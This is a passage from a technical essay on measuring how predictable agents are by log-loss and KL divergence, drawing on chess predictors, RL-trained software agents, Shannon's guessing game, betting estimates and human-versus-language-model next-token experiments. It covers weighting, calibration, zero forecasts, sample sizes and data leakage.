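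The chain rule makes this possible, but the two pairs of numbers cover different text. The action loss covers only the tokens of the command, while the ratio also covers the reasoning the model writes before it. Some of the 228 may therefore come from changes in the trained agent's written reasoning that have little effect on its commands. The ratio also includes only successful trajectories.

The paper calls the action loss "per-token", but its formula sums the losses of all the tokens in an action without dividing by the number of tokens. The formula is almost certainly right, because a loss of 10.25 nats per token would mean a perplexity of about 28,000, which is not credible for a model predicting text it wrote itself. As a total for a whole command, 10.25 nats (14.8 bits) is reasonable.

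Even for the commands alone, the 12.20 nats combine the trained agent's own entropy with the base model's errors in predicting it, so the gap of 1.95 nats between 12.20 and 10.25 is not the excess loss. If training made the agent less random, the errors account for more than 1.95 nats per action. Over the 50 turns that Terminal-Bench allowed, even 1.95 nats per action would add up to about 98 nats without any single command looking strange.

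The ratio is closer to a measure of excess loss. If the trained agent drew its responses from $\pi_{\text{RL}}$, the average ratio over all its trajectories would equal the KL divergence between the two policies, which is the base model's excess loss as a predictor. For the base model's own trajectories, the average would be minus a KL divergence, so it could not be above zero, but the reported value is 26. Selecting only successful trajectories could explain this, since training favoured success. The sampling settings could also explain it, because the researchers evaluated their agents at a temperature of 0.6 and cut off the least likely tokens, which probably made the agents' actual policies narrower than the ones in the formula. Either way, 228 nats is not a clean estimate of the excess loss.

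Longer outputs are not the main cause of the difference. When the researchers paired trajectories from the same task with token counts within 10% of each other, the trained agent's ratio was still 185.9 nats higher. On a second benchmark, which tests software tool use, the difference was 805.8 nats. Separating commands from reasoning would require computing the ratio on the command tokens alone, for both failed and successful trajectories.

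## Choosing the situations to average over

The cross-entropy of an agent's actions is an average over situations, so it depends on which situations go into the average and how much each one counts. Let $d(h)$ be the weight of situation $h$, with the weights adding up to 1, and let $\ell(h)$ be the expected surprisal of the agent's next action there. The measure is then

$$L=\sum_h d(h)\,\ell(h).$$

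The policy $p$ and the forecast $q$ determine $\ell$. If the observer simply records the agent at work, the agent also determines much of $d$, because its earlier actions affect what it faces next. For example, a chess player who likes to trade queens early will meet fewer complicated positions.

### One driver, three averages

Suppose a driver takes the motorway on 90% of trips and the back streets on 10%, but the predictor expects the motorway only 20% of the time. At the driver's next decision, the expected surprisal is 0.2 bits on the motorway and 3 bits in the back streets. The average loss at that decision is 0.48 bits if the observer weights the two situations by how often the driver is actually in them, and 2.44 bits if the observer uses the predictor's expected frequencies.

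| Situations | Share on the motorway | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Those the driver reaches | 90% | 0.48 |
| A shared set, half of each | 50% | 1.60 |
| Those the predictor would reach | 20% | 2.44 |

The driver's policy and the predictor's forecasts are the same in every row.

The figure of 0.48 bits is right for a passenger who wants to know how often this driver will surprise them. It is a poor basis for comparing two drivers, because it depends on both where they go and how predictable they are there.

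With a shared set, the researcher puts every agent in the same situations, as in a driving simulator, so any difference between agents comes from what they do there. But the set may include situations that an agent would always avoid and omit the ones where it behaves most strangely. Software is also much easier to put in a chosen situation than a person is. Tang and colleagues compared skilled, advanced and master chess players using positions from each group's own games, so some of the differences between the groups may come from the positions.

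The figure of 2.44 bits applies if the predictor drives according to its own forecasts of the driver's actions, then predicts what the driver would have done at the next decision. This matters when a program learns to imitate an expert and then replaces them. Its mistakes lead it into situations the expert seldom reaches, where it has had little chance to learn. Tuyls and colleagues measured how well their networks forecast an expert's actions in situations from the expert's own games, but a network's score in a game depended on the situations it reached by its own play.

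### Eight agents and one set of records

Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, tested how well shared situations can stand in for the ones that agents reach themselves. Each of their agents is a language model combined with a harness, the software that manages its history, planning and reasoning. They wanted to know the KL divergence between the trajectories of two agents, $i$ and $j$. The environment responds to both agents by the same rules, so its probabilities cancel, which leaves

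$$K_{ij}=\mathbb E_i\sum_{t<T} D\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_j(\cdot\mid h_t)\big).$$

Here $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the two policies, $T$ is the number of actions in a trajectory, and $\mathbb E_i$ is the average over trajectories that agent $i$ produces. $K_{ij}$ is the total excess loss per trajectory that a predictor would incur by using $j$'s policy to forecast $i$ in the situations that $i$ reaches. Swapping the agents also changes the situations being averaged over, so $K_{ji}$ usually differs from $K_{ij}$. The researchers averaged the two.

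They measured this directly for eight language models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Each model attempted the same 988 tasks, and every model then computed the probability of every action in all 7,904 trajectories. This takes a lot of compute, because each new agent needs its own runs and the number of pairs to score grows with the square of the number of agents.

Their less compute-intensive estimate needs only one fixed collection of recorded trajectories, and for this test they used the same 7,904. They compute the log-probability each model assigns to each recorded action, given the history before it. They then subtract each model's average log-probability from its values, take the mean squared difference between two models, and multiply by half the average trajectory length.

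The estimate works because the KL divergence between two nearly identical distributions is about half the average squared log-ratio of their probabilities. For a 50/50 policy and a 55/45 forecast, both quantities are about 0.005 nats. The approximation gets worse as the distributions differ more. With a 99/1 forecast for the same policy, the KL divergence is 1.61 nats and the approximation gives 3.94.

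Across the 28 pairs of models, the estimate had a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with the direct measurement. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was 0.95. But the estimate was too high by a median factor of 7.5. Increasing the number of recorded trajectories from 100 to 3,200 reduced the typical variation between repeated samples from 7.4% to 1.0%, but the factor stayed between 7.5 and 7.6, so more data won't correct the overestimate. A version that adds up the log-ratios over a whole trajectory before squaring ranked the pairs almost as well (0.94) but was too high by a factor of 74.

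Fujikawa and colleagues also derive a bound on the estimate's error. One of its terms covers the mismatch between the recorded trajectories and those the agents would produce:

$$\tfrac12\,\lambda\,T_{\max}\,\varepsilon^2.$$

In this term, $T_{\max}$ is the maximum number of actions in a trajectory, and $\varepsilon$ is a limit on the log-ratio between the two agents' probabilities for any action. The mismatch $\lambda$ limits how far either agent's probability for any set of trajectories can differ from that set's share in the source of the records. The squared log-ratios in one trajectory sum to at most $T_{\max}\varepsilon^2$, so averaging over the wrong trajectories can shift the mean of this sum by at most $\lambda T_{\max}\varepsilon^2$, and the factor of one half comes from the approximation.

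The KL divergence can't exceed $\tfrac12T_{\max}\varepsilon^2$, so $\lambda$ bounds the mismatch error as a fraction of the largest possible divergence. With trajectories of up to 50 actions and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the divergence is at most 0.25 nats, and a $\lambda$ of 0.2 allows an error of up to 0.05 nats. In the eight-model experiment, the records were an equal mixture of all eight models' trajectories, so $\lambda$ could be as high as 7/8 if the models' trajectories hardly overlapped. The theorem guarantees little in that case, and the researchers say that it covers only pairs of very similar agents. The high correlations are therefore an empirical finding about eight models in one environment.

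The choice of situations probably accounts for only part of the factor of 7.5. The squared formula can overstate the divergence between models that disagree strongly. It also counts recorded actions that neither model would take. If one model gives such an action a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, that step adds about 24 nats to its trajectory's contribution, although the difference would almost never affect what either model does. A researcher with access to both models' full forecasts in each recorded situation could compute the KL divergence there exactly, and any remaining gap would come from the situations.

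The choice of records mattered less for the ranking. With 500 trajectories from only two of the models, the Spearman correlation with the direct measurement fell to 0.88, though the scoring rules also differed slightly. Those 500 trajectories were also used to build a larger map of 100 models. When models were run in ALFWorld, neighbours on the map took more similar sequences of actions than models of similar size did. Shared records therefore seem good enough to show which agents behave alike, but they can't reveal differences in situations that aren't in the records.

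### What chess researchers leave out

Chess researchers seldom average over every move in a game. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, the paper that introduced Allie, left out each player's first five moves, to reduce the effect of memorised openings. They also left out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, because players short of time move more randomly. This produced the positions on which Monroe and colleagues later tested Maia-3. (Monroe and colleagues describe the filter as removing the first 10 moves, counting each player's moves separately.)

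The filtered average measures how predictable players are after the opening, while they still have time to think. It is little use for forecasting the last seconds of a blitz game. The filter also removes a larger share of moves from players who manage their time badly, so the same rule can keep quite different parts of two players' games.

Siu and Istead report results with and without the first ten half-moves, which shows how much one filter can matter. These are the accuracies of three predictors on blitz games:

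| Predictor | Opening left out | Opening included |
|---|---|---|
| Original Maia networks | 50.8% | 50.4% |
| Maia-2 | 52.3% | 49.6% |
| Allie | 56.4% | 55.7% |

Maia-2 beats the older networks if the opening is left out and loses to them if it is included. The same reversal occurs in the other three collections of human games that Siu and Istead tested this way. They explain that Maia-2 was never trained on the first ten half-moves. Its errors there come from missing training data and are very weak evidence about the players. Siu and Istead don't report log-loss, but Maia-2 stays ahead on the blitz games either way when the networks are compared by the average probability they give to the move played. Its lead shrinks from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4 when the opening is included.

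Opening moves were harder for Allie to predict than later moves in a different sample of online games, but easier in over-the-board games. Leaving out the opening raised its accuracy from 53.9% to 54.9% in the online games and lowered it from 55.7% to 54.5% in the over-the-board games. Many players know openings by heart, which might make those moves easier to predict. Perhaps over-the-board players stick more closely to well-known lines, while online players experiment.

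Zhong and colleagues found that in games between the weakest players, the average surprisal under their 5-gram models rose towards the middlegame. Across all groups, their move predictor was least accurate at about 50 half-moves. They attribute this to the larger number of reasonable moves in the middlegame. That may be part of the cause, but models with only four moves of history would do worse after the opening anyway. Plotting the log-loss by move number for a predictor that sees the whole board would show how much of the rise comes from the game itself.

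Leaving out forced moves raises the average. Suppose ten of a player's forty moves were the only legal ones, and a predictor that knows the rules had no loss on them. An average of 2 bits over all forty moves then becomes 2.67 bits over the other thirty. Similarly, a software agent that has to confirm every command takes many nearly automatic actions. Either average is legitimate if the researcher says which one it is and how many actions were forced.

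A filter should use only information available to the predictor before the action. Zhang and colleagues also give Allie's accuracy by the type of move the human played. It was 74.3% when the player castled and 86.9% when the player promoted a pawn, compared with 55.7% for all moves. These figures measure how often Allie predicted castling or promotion when the player went on to do it. They don't show that positions in which castling is legal are easy to predict, because they leave out every case in which Allie predicted castling and the player did something else. A predictor that chose castling whenever it was legal would score 100% on castling moves.

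### Less surprising everywhere, more surprising on average

Even with sensible filters, an average over each agent's own situations can rank two agents in the wrong order. In the following example, agent A surprises the predictor less than agent B in both easy and hard positions, but A faces many more hard positions.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in easy positions (bits) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
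| Loss in hard positions (bits) | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Share of hard positions | 70% | 20% |
| Average over own positions | 2.25 | 1.34 |
| Average with half of each | 1.75 | 2.15 |

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Using the same weights for both agents prevents it. If hard positions have weight $w$, A's average is $0.5+2.5w$ and B's is $0.8+2.7w$, so A is less surprising whatever the weight.

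The 0.91-bit gap between the original averages also splits into two parts. If B met hard positions as often as A does, its average would be 2.69 bits, 1.35 more than it actually is. With that same mixture of positions, A's average is 0.44 bits lower than B's would be. The gap is therefore 1.35 bits from A's harder positions minus 0.44 bits from its more predictable play.

The original figures are still correct for someone forecasting A's real games, who will have a loss of 2.25 bits per move. If A steers towards complicated positions on purpose, that is part of how it plays. Fixed weights only remove the effect of that choice from the comparison.

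The researcher must classify positions by features that don't depend on the measured surprisal, such as the number of legal moves. If "hard" meant "high in surprisal", the comparison would be circular. Each agent must also have played enough positions of each kind, because if A never plays an easy position, no weighting can show what it would do there. Even when both requirements are met, positions within a category can differ, so A's hard positions may be harder than B's.

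If A were less surprising than the other agent in easy positions but more surprising in hard ones, the choice of weights would determine which agent appeared more predictable. In that case it is better to report the losses for easy and hard positions separately than to pick a weight and rank the agents by their averages.

### When a few decisions carry the loss

The average can hide how unevenly the loss is spread. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions. Eighty are routine, with an expected loss of 0.05 bits each, and the other twenty have an expected loss of 3 bits each. The total is 64 bits, of which the twenty contribute 60, so the average is 0.64 bits per decision. An agent with an expected loss of 0.64 bits on every decision has the same average, but the predictor can forecast the first agent almost perfectly on all but twenty decisions.

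This makes the average sensitive to the choice of situations. If a filter removes ten of the twenty difficult decisions, the average falls from 0.64 to 0.38 bits. Removing ten routine ones instead raises it only to 0.71.

Language models show a pattern like this when they write out their reasoning. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only a small share of tokens have high entropy, and that these tend to be points where the reasoning could go in several directions. In reinforcement learning, updating only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked about as well as updating on all tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, and better for larger models. They measured the model's own entropy, which doesn't show where an outside predictor's excess loss would fall.

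Sorting decisions by the surprisal that actually occurred can make unpredictability look more concentrated in a few situations than it is. If an agent turns left 90% of the time at every junction, and the predictor knows this, then all the junctions are equally hard to predict, with an expected loss of 0.47 bits each. But each left turn has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and each right turn 3.32, so the 10% of turns that go right account for 71% of the total. To find out whether some situations are harder to predict than others, a researcher has to compare expected losses, either by resampling the agent or by averaging over many similar situations.

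### By decision, by episode or by stakes

The researcher still has to decide whether to weight every decision equally or every game equally. Suppose a player has one game of 20 moves with an average loss of 1 bit, and another of 80 moves with an average loss of 3 bits. The average is 2.6 bits if every decision counts equally and 2 bits if every game does. The first is the expected loss on a move picked at random from the whole record, and the second is the expected loss when a game is picked at random first and then a move from it. Moves from the same game also tend to resemble one another, which affects the margin of error.

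Weighting by decision can make a failing agent look predictable. Suppose a software agent takes ten actions with a loss of 2 bits each, gets stuck, and then repeats one command forty times with a loss of 0.05 bits each. Its average loss falls from 2 bits to 0.44, while its total loss for the episode rises from 20 bits to 22. The divergence that Fujikawa and colleagues measured is also a total per trajectory, so long trajectories can contribute more to it than short ones.

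An observer concerned with safety or money may care much more about some decisions than others. Suppose an agent reads 99 files, with a loss of 0.1 bits each time, and then decides whether to delete a database, with a loss of 5 bits. The unweighted average is 0.15 bits per decision. If the database decision counts a hundred times as much as reading a file, the weighted average is 2.56 bits. The observer has to choose the factor of a hundred by judging the consequences, since information theory doesn't determine it.

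The weight has to depend on the situation and not on the action the agent then takes, or the log-loss no longer rewards honest forecasts. Suppose the agent deletes the database 10% of the time, and the researcher counts a case nine times if it ends in deletion and once if it doesn't. A predictor who knows the true probability would then minimize expected loss by forecasting deletion at 50%. If every decision about the database has the same weight whatever the agent does, the best forecast is 10%.

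## Obtaining the probabilities and estimating the average

After choosing the predictor, the actions and the situations, a researcher needs the probability the predictor gave each recorded action before it happened. A network built for this purpose, such as Maia-3, outputs a probability for every legal chess move. A language model may provide only token probabilities, or only its answer, and most people have never put a probability on a chess move. The method of obtaining the probabilities can change the loss by more than the difference the researcher hoped to measure.

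### From tokens to moves

Suppose a language model forecasts the next move in a chess game, and its provider returns token probabilities. The researcher multiplies the token probabilities within each spelling of a move, then adds the results for all the spellings. If a knight's move to f3 has a probability of 0.20 as "Nf3" and 0.04 as "g1f3", which gives the starting and ending squares, the move's probability is 0.24.

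The same sums over all the legal moves might total only 0.80, because the model also gives some probability to illegal moves and to remarks about the game. Dividing by 0.80 raises the probability of the knight's move to 0.30 and lowers its surprisal from 2.06 bits to 1.74. Every other legal move in that position gets the same 0.32-bit reduction. In effect, this step gives the predictor the rules of chess. That is reasonable for measuring how well the model predicts a player's choice among legal moves, but not for measuring how well it forecasts unaided. Researchers who report the average reduction let readers convert between the averages with and without this step.

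A short answer can also be the beginning of a longer one. If the prompt numbers the options from 1 to 12, the probability of the token "1" may include cases where the model goes on to write "12". Multiplying this probability by the probability that the answer ends after "1" removes those cases.

Some providers reveal probabilities for only the most likely tokens, such as the five that Cao and colleagues could read. If those five probabilities add up to 0.97, a one-token action outside the list has a probability of at most 0.03. Its surprisal is therefore at least 5.06 bits, but the list doesn't give its exact value.

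If a model reasons in writing before it answers, its final probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to produce. For example, it might assign a probability of 80% to the move that was played after one piece of reasoning and 20% after another. A predictor that reasons twice and averages the forecasts gives the move 50%, for a surprisal of 1 bit. A predictor that reasons only once has an expected surprisal of 1.32 bits, the average of the two separate surprisals. Averaging the forecasts never gives a higher surprisal than averaging the surprisals, so a researcher who compares two models should use the same number of runs for both.

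### Models that only answer

If a provider returns only text, the researcher can ask the model to state a probability for each action. This takes few queries, but the stated probabilities may not add up to 1, may include zeros, and may not match how often the model would give each answer if asked repeatedly. The researcher can divide each probability by their sum to make them add up to 1, but should still describe the measured loss as the loss of the model's stated forecasts.

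The alternative is to ask the model for the action itself many times and use the frequencies. If $c$ of $K$ answers match the action the agent took, the estimated probability is $c/K$ and the estimated surprisal is $-\log_2(c/K)$. When $c=0$, the estimated surprisal is infinite, even if the model gives the action a nonzero probability. An action with a true probability of 1% has a 22% chance of never appearing in 150 answers. A milder problem affects actions that do appear. Because the logarithm is curved, chance fluctuations in $c$ raise the average estimate by roughly $(1-q)/(2Kq)$ nats when the true probability is $q$ and the expected count $Kq$ is not small. With 150 answers and a probability of 10%, the excess is about 0.04 bits.

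Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) sampled answers this way in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* because token probabilities weren't consistently available for the models they tested. They used the two-step task to test whether ordinary language models could predict human choices about as well as Centaur, a model trained for that purpose. In each round, a player first picks one of two rockets, each of which usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens, and each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts during the game. The 150 rounds produced 300 human decisions, and the researchers collected 150 answers from each of five models for each decision. The models weren't trained on the task, but software retrieved information about its rewards and added it to the prompt.

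No human choice had a count of zero, so the researchers didn't need to adjust any probabilities. The average losses ranged from 0.54 nats per decision for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.58 for DeepSeek R1, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. Centaur's published figure is 0.51, but it comes directly from token probabilities, and Da Pelo and colleagues warn that the comparison is only descriptive.

A bigger difficulty is that the researchers set the sampling temperature to 0. If the model had always given its most likely answer, it would have matched each human choice either 150 times or never, and each loss would have been zero or infinite. The finite averages therefore come entirely from variation that this setting should have suppressed. That variation must have been large, since a loss of 0.54 nats corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 58%. Da Pelo and colleagues cite earlier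 evidence that repeated calls at temperature 0 can give different answers. Even so, the frequencies describe the hosted service on the days of the test and may be far from the probabilities inside the model. Sampling at temperature 1, with no cut-off for unlikely tokens, would estimate those probabilities.

### Shannon's guessing game

People can't return token probabilities either, and they get bored long before their 150th answer. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon found a way to learn something from their guesses alone. The agent in his experiments is the writer of a text, and each action is one of 27 symbols (the 26 letters and the space).

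In the simplest version of Shannon's experiment, a person guessed the next letter, learned the right one, and moved on. One reader got 89 of 129 letters right. In the second version, the person kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. On a sample of 102 symbols, the reader needed one guess for 79 of them, two guesses for 8, and more than five for another 8. For the main experiment, Shannon took a hundred 15-letter passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and added a test in which the reader knew the previous 100 letters. In that test, the first guess was right 80 times in 100 and the second 7 times.

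The numbers of guesses contain all the information in the text. An identical twin of the reader, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could reconstruct every letter from them. Shannon could therefore use them to bound the entropy $H$ of the next letter. If $g_i$ is the share of letters that took $i$ guesses (with $g_{28}=0$), then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(g_i-g_{i+1})\log_2 i\;\le\;H\;\le\;-\sum_{i=1}^{27} g_i\log_2 g_i.$$

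When the guesser knows the preceding 100 letters, Shannon's bounds on the entropy of English are 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. He proved the lower bound only for an ideal guesser, but rough calculations persuaded him that it also holds for his human data.

The bounds are far apart because a ranking of guesses doesn't record how confident the reader is in each one. Suppose a reader gets 75% of letters on the first guess and the rest on the second. The reader might be certain of half the letters and consider two candidates equally likely for the other half, which gives an average loss of 0.5 bits. Or the reader might always think the first guess is 75% likely, which gives 0.81 bits. Both cases produce the same guess counts, and the two formulas return 0.5 and 0.81 as the bounds.

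Shannon's upper bound is also the log-loss of a predictor that takes the person's ranking and always gives probability $g_1$ to the first guess, $g_2$ to the second, and so on. The same method is easy to use for chess. A spectator ranks the moves from most to least likely, and the researcher gives each rank a probability fitted to earlier games.

### Betting on the next letter

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced the guesses with bets, which do show confidence. The subject divides all of their money among the 27 symbols, and the stake on the right one pays 27 for 1. As in Kelly's argument about gamblers, the money grows fastest in the long run for a subject who bets in proportion to their probabilities. If the subject starts with 1 unit and has $S_n$ after $n$ letters, the estimate in bits per letter is

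$$\left(1-\frac1n\log_{27}S_n\right)\log_2 27.$$

A subject who always spreads the money evenly still has 1 unit at the end and scores 4.75 bits. One who always bets half the money on the right letter multiplies the total by 13.5 with each letter and scores 1 bit.

Twelve subjects each spent about five hours betting on 75 characters from a Jefferson biography. They averaged 1.59 bits per character, and the best scored 1.29. The estimate based on their average winnings was 1.34, much closer to the best subject than to the typical one, because a fund that splits its money equally among twelve bettors ends with at least a twelfth of what it would have made by giving everything to the best one. Splitting the money therefore adds at most $\log_2 12 = 3.58$ bits to the total loss, or 0.05 bits for each of the 75 characters. Another way of combining the subjects gave 1.25 bits, the figure that Teahan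 and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, quote from the study. That figure measures the combined predictions of twelve people, and an individual reader would probably do a good deal worse.

Bets reflect people's errors about probability as well as their knowledge. *Evaluating the Human Language Model*, a set of lecture slides, notes that people overestimate unlikely events when they bet, which raises the entropy estimate. Someone who keeps 10% of their money on letters that together come up 1% of the time adds about 0.10 bits per letter to the estimate, however well they know English.

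### People and language models on the same text

Both methods become unwieldy with tokens, since GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has about 50,000 of them. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, therefore ran two experiments on ordinary web text, one that collected guesses and one that collected probabilities.

In the first, 60 people saw a passage one token at a time and typed the token they thought most likely to come next. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and a much smaller model, with 125 million parameters, beat every person. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap may come from how the tokenizer splits text. Counting only tokens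 that were whole words shrank the models' lead considerably, but it also removed many rare names that models had learned and people hadn't.

The second experiment estimated people's perplexity from comparisons. On each round, one of 54 participants saw a prompt and two candidate tokens. One was the true next token and the other came from the smallest GPT-2. The participant chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that the first candidate was the true one. Let $r(x,y)$ be how many times likelier the participant thinks token $x$ is than the true token $y$. Since a person's probabilities for all tokens must add up to 1, the probability of the true token is

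$$h(y)=\frac{1}{\sum_x r(x,y)}.$$

With four possible tokens whose probabilities, divided by the true token's, are 1 (the true token itself), 2, 1/2 and 1/2, the ratios sum to 4, so the true token's probability is 1/4, or 25%. Nobody can answer 50,000 such questions about one prompt, so the researchers compared the true token with about ten tokens drawn from GPT-2 and weighted each ratio by the inverse of that token's chance of being drawn. They had to treat all the participants as one predictor with a single set of probabilities. They also designed the payments so that participants could ignore where the false candidate came from. Otherwise, a participant who knew which tokens GPT-2 tends to produce could have identified the false candidate without thinking about the text.

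People had a higher perplexity than even this small GPT-2. The method can make people's loss look too low or too high. Ten draws will usually miss the rare tokens that would add most to the sum, which lowers the estimate. When Shlegeris and colleagues tried the method on language models with known losses, the estimates were up to 0.5 bits too low with about 40 draws. However, some participants found the scoring hard to follow, and the researchers think poor calibration accounts for part of the high figure. The ranking is therefore fairly secure, but the experiment can't show how much of people's loss comes from not knowing which token comes next and how much from being bad at stating odds.

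*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge than people do. This matters when comparing how well people and models plan, but it isn't a flaw when measuring predictability, because a predictor's knowledge is part of the predictor.

The task is much more manageable in chess, where a position has about 35 legal moves. A person can divide 100 points between the few moves they take seriously and "anything else", and the researcher then splits the "anything else" points equally among the remaining moves. Someone who puts no points on "anything else" will sooner or later see a move to which they gave zero probability, which makes their loss infinite.

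### Forecasts of zero

The usual cure for zeros is to mix a little of the equal-chances forecast into every forecast. With $m$ legal actions and a share of 1%,

$$q'(a)=0.99\,q(a)+\frac{0.01}{m}.$$

The new probability is never less than 99% of the old one, so the mixture adds at most $-\log_2 0.99 = 0.0145$ bits to the surprisal of any action. The new probability is also at least $0.01/m$, so with 35 legal moves the surprisal can't exceed $\log_2 3500$, or about 11.8 bits.

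The choice of share matters when forecasts of zero are common. With a share of 0.1%, the cap rises to 15.1 bits. If 5% of an agent's moves had a forecast of zero, the smaller share would raise the average loss by about 0.15 bits for the same agent and forecasts. The researcher should therefore fix the share before looking at the results, or fit it on separate games, and report how many actions had a forecast of zero. Leaving those actions out would be worse, because it would remove the predictor's largest errors from the average.

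For sampled answers, many researchers add a small number $\alpha$ to every count, which makes the estimate $(c+\alpha)/(K+\alpha m)$. Adding 1 is harmless with 150 answers and two options, but not with ten answers and 35 moves, where a move that the model gave all ten times would get a probability of only 24%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that move would get 75%, and a move that never appeared would get 0.7%.

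Shannon's data show the same problem on a small scale. In the test with 100 letters known, the third guess was never right, although the fourth was right three times. Nobody would conclude that third guesses are always wrong. Mahoney recalculated the bounds after averaging each count with its neighbours. The lower bound hardly moved, from 0.648 to 0.678 bits, but the upper bound rose from 1.242 to 1.431. (Shannon's published 1.3 reflects his own smoothing, which shared out the small counts evenly.)

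### Good rankings, bad probabilities

A predictor can rank the actions well and still have a high loss because it is overconfident. The forecaster who said 99/1 about an agent that turns left 60% of the time was right that left was more likely, but had a loss of 2.67 bits. Temperature fitting often corrects overconfidence, and it doesn't change the ranking of the actions. The researcher applies a temperature $T$ to the forecast, as software does when it samples from a language model, and picks the $T$ that gives the lowest loss. For the 99/1 forecast, the best value is about 11, which turns it into 60/40 and cuts the loss to 0.97 bits.

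The researcher has to fit $T$ on games that aren't part of the final measurement. Otherwise $T$ will be slightly tuned to the games used to score the predictor. Fitting a single number takes little data, but it can correct only a general tendency. If a predictor is overconfident in the opening and underconfident in the endgame, one temperature will improve its forecasts in one phase and worsen them in the other. A forecast of zero also stays at zero at any temperature, so the predictor still needs the 1% mixture afterwards.

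The losses before and after fitting belong to two different predictors. The loss before fitting is the relevant one for judging whether Deep Blue's programmers could have forecast its moves, because nobody would have corrected their odds. The loss after fitting is a closer measure of how much their chess knowledge helps predict the moves. A large gap between the two shows that much of the original loss came from misjudged confidence. The results should include both losses and the value of $T$.

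When people make the forecasts, the researcher can replace each stated confidence level with how often forecasts at that level proved right in earlier rounds. Da Pelo and colleagues' frequencies would be a natural place to try a similar correction, because a temperature of 0 tends to make sampled forecasts too extreme.

### How many actions are enough

Shannon proved that his upper bound can't rise when an ideal guesser sees more of the text. But in his data, it rose from 2.2 bits with five letters known to 2.8 bits with six, because he estimated each figure from only a hundred letters.

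If the surprisals have a standard deviation $s$ and the actions are independent, the average of $n$ of them has a standard error of $s/\sqrt n$. With a standard deviation of 2 bits, it takes $(2/0.03)^2$, or about 4,400, actions to get a standard error of 0.03 bits. The 95% interval then extends roughly 0.06 bits on either side of the average. Halving its width takes four times as many actions.

Actions in the same game aren't independent, however. A strange opening can make the predictor's forecasts poor for twenty moves. If the surprisals of any two moves in a game have correlation $\rho$, and each game contributes $k$ moves, the variance of the average grows by a factor of $1+(k-1)\rho$. For 40 moves and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.95, so the required sample grows from 4,400 moves to about 13,000, or about 330 games.

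The bootstrap gives an interval for the average loss without requiring an estimate of $\rho$. The researcher draws whole games at random from the record, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, and recomputes the average loss. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. The unit drawn should be the largest one within which actions resemble each other. Cao and colleagues resampled whole participant sessions. If a few players supplied most of the games, the researcher should resample players. Shlegeris and colleagues repeated their perplexity estimate a hundred times, each time leaving out a random half of the participants, and people still did worse than the models. This rules out a handful of participants who did poorly as the explanation, but the estimate still depends on the same 120 prompts.

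A perplexity estimate can be imprecise even when the record is very large. As a check on their models, Shlegeris and colleagues also scored them on 1,024 passages of up to 256 tokens each. The smallest model's accuracy was 48.3% ± 0.9 points, but its perplexity was 29.3 ± 11.2. A few unusual passages can dominate perplexity because it is an exponential of the loss. Computing the interval in bits and then converting its endpoints to perplexity makes the interval more stable.

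An interval computed from the record doesn't account for surprises that didn't occur in it. If one move in a thousand has a surprisal of 20 bits, those moves add 0.02 bits to the true average, but a sample of 200 moves has an 82% chance of containing none of them. The 1% mixture caps the surprisal of any move, which limits the error from missing such moves.

Comparing two predictors takes far fewer actions if both forecast the same ones. An action that gets a low probability from one predictor usually gets a low probability from the other, so most of the noise cancels when the researcher subtracts the two surprisals action by action. Suppose each predictor's surprisal has a standard deviation of 2 bits and the correlation between the two is 0.9. The difference then has a standard deviation of 0.89 bits, and a standard error of 0.03 bits takes about 900 independent actions. If each predictor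 had its own set of actions, each set would need about 8,900. The researcher still resamples whole games, keeping both predictors' surprisals for each game together.

Da Pelo and colleagues couldn't run a paired comparison between their models and Centaur because they didn't have Centaur's loss on each decision. Instead, they estimated its standard deviation from its published confidence interval, assumed 300 decisions, and compared the averages as if they came from separate samples. By this test, Llama 4 Maverick's deficit of 0.028 nats wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.095$), but DeepSeek R1's deficit of 0.058 nats was ($p = 0.002$). They present these tests as supplementary. The non-significant result is weak evidence that Llama 4 Maverick and Centaur predict equally well, since a paired comparison might have detected the same gap.

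### Forecasts that have seen the answer

A low loss means nothing if the predictor had access to the actions. Chess games are an obvious risk, since language models train on web text and the web is full of published games. The same goes for a software agent's logs if someone has posted them online. Several patterns should make a researcher suspicious:

- The loss is much lower on games from before the predictor's training data ended than on later games between similar players.
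- In a famous game, the loss drops to almost nothing once enough moves have gone by to identify it, and stays there even for moves that strong players find bizarre.
- The predictor still forecasts well when the prompt contains only the players' names, the date and the move number.
- Over a long record, the loss is lower than the agent's own entropy, which an honest forecast can manage only by luck.

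Shlegeris and colleagues looked for the first kind of pattern by comparing text from their models' training set with text held back from it. Accuracy was almost the same on both (57.9% and 58.0% for the largest model in the check), and they concluded that memorisation was very unlikely to matter. But all three models had a lower perplexity on the training text (9.6 against 12.5 for the largest), which may be a sign of memorisation, although the margins of error on the held-back text are wide enough for this to be chance. A model that had partly memorised a text could give the right token more probability without changing its top guess, so a check for leakage should use the log-loss as well as accuracy.

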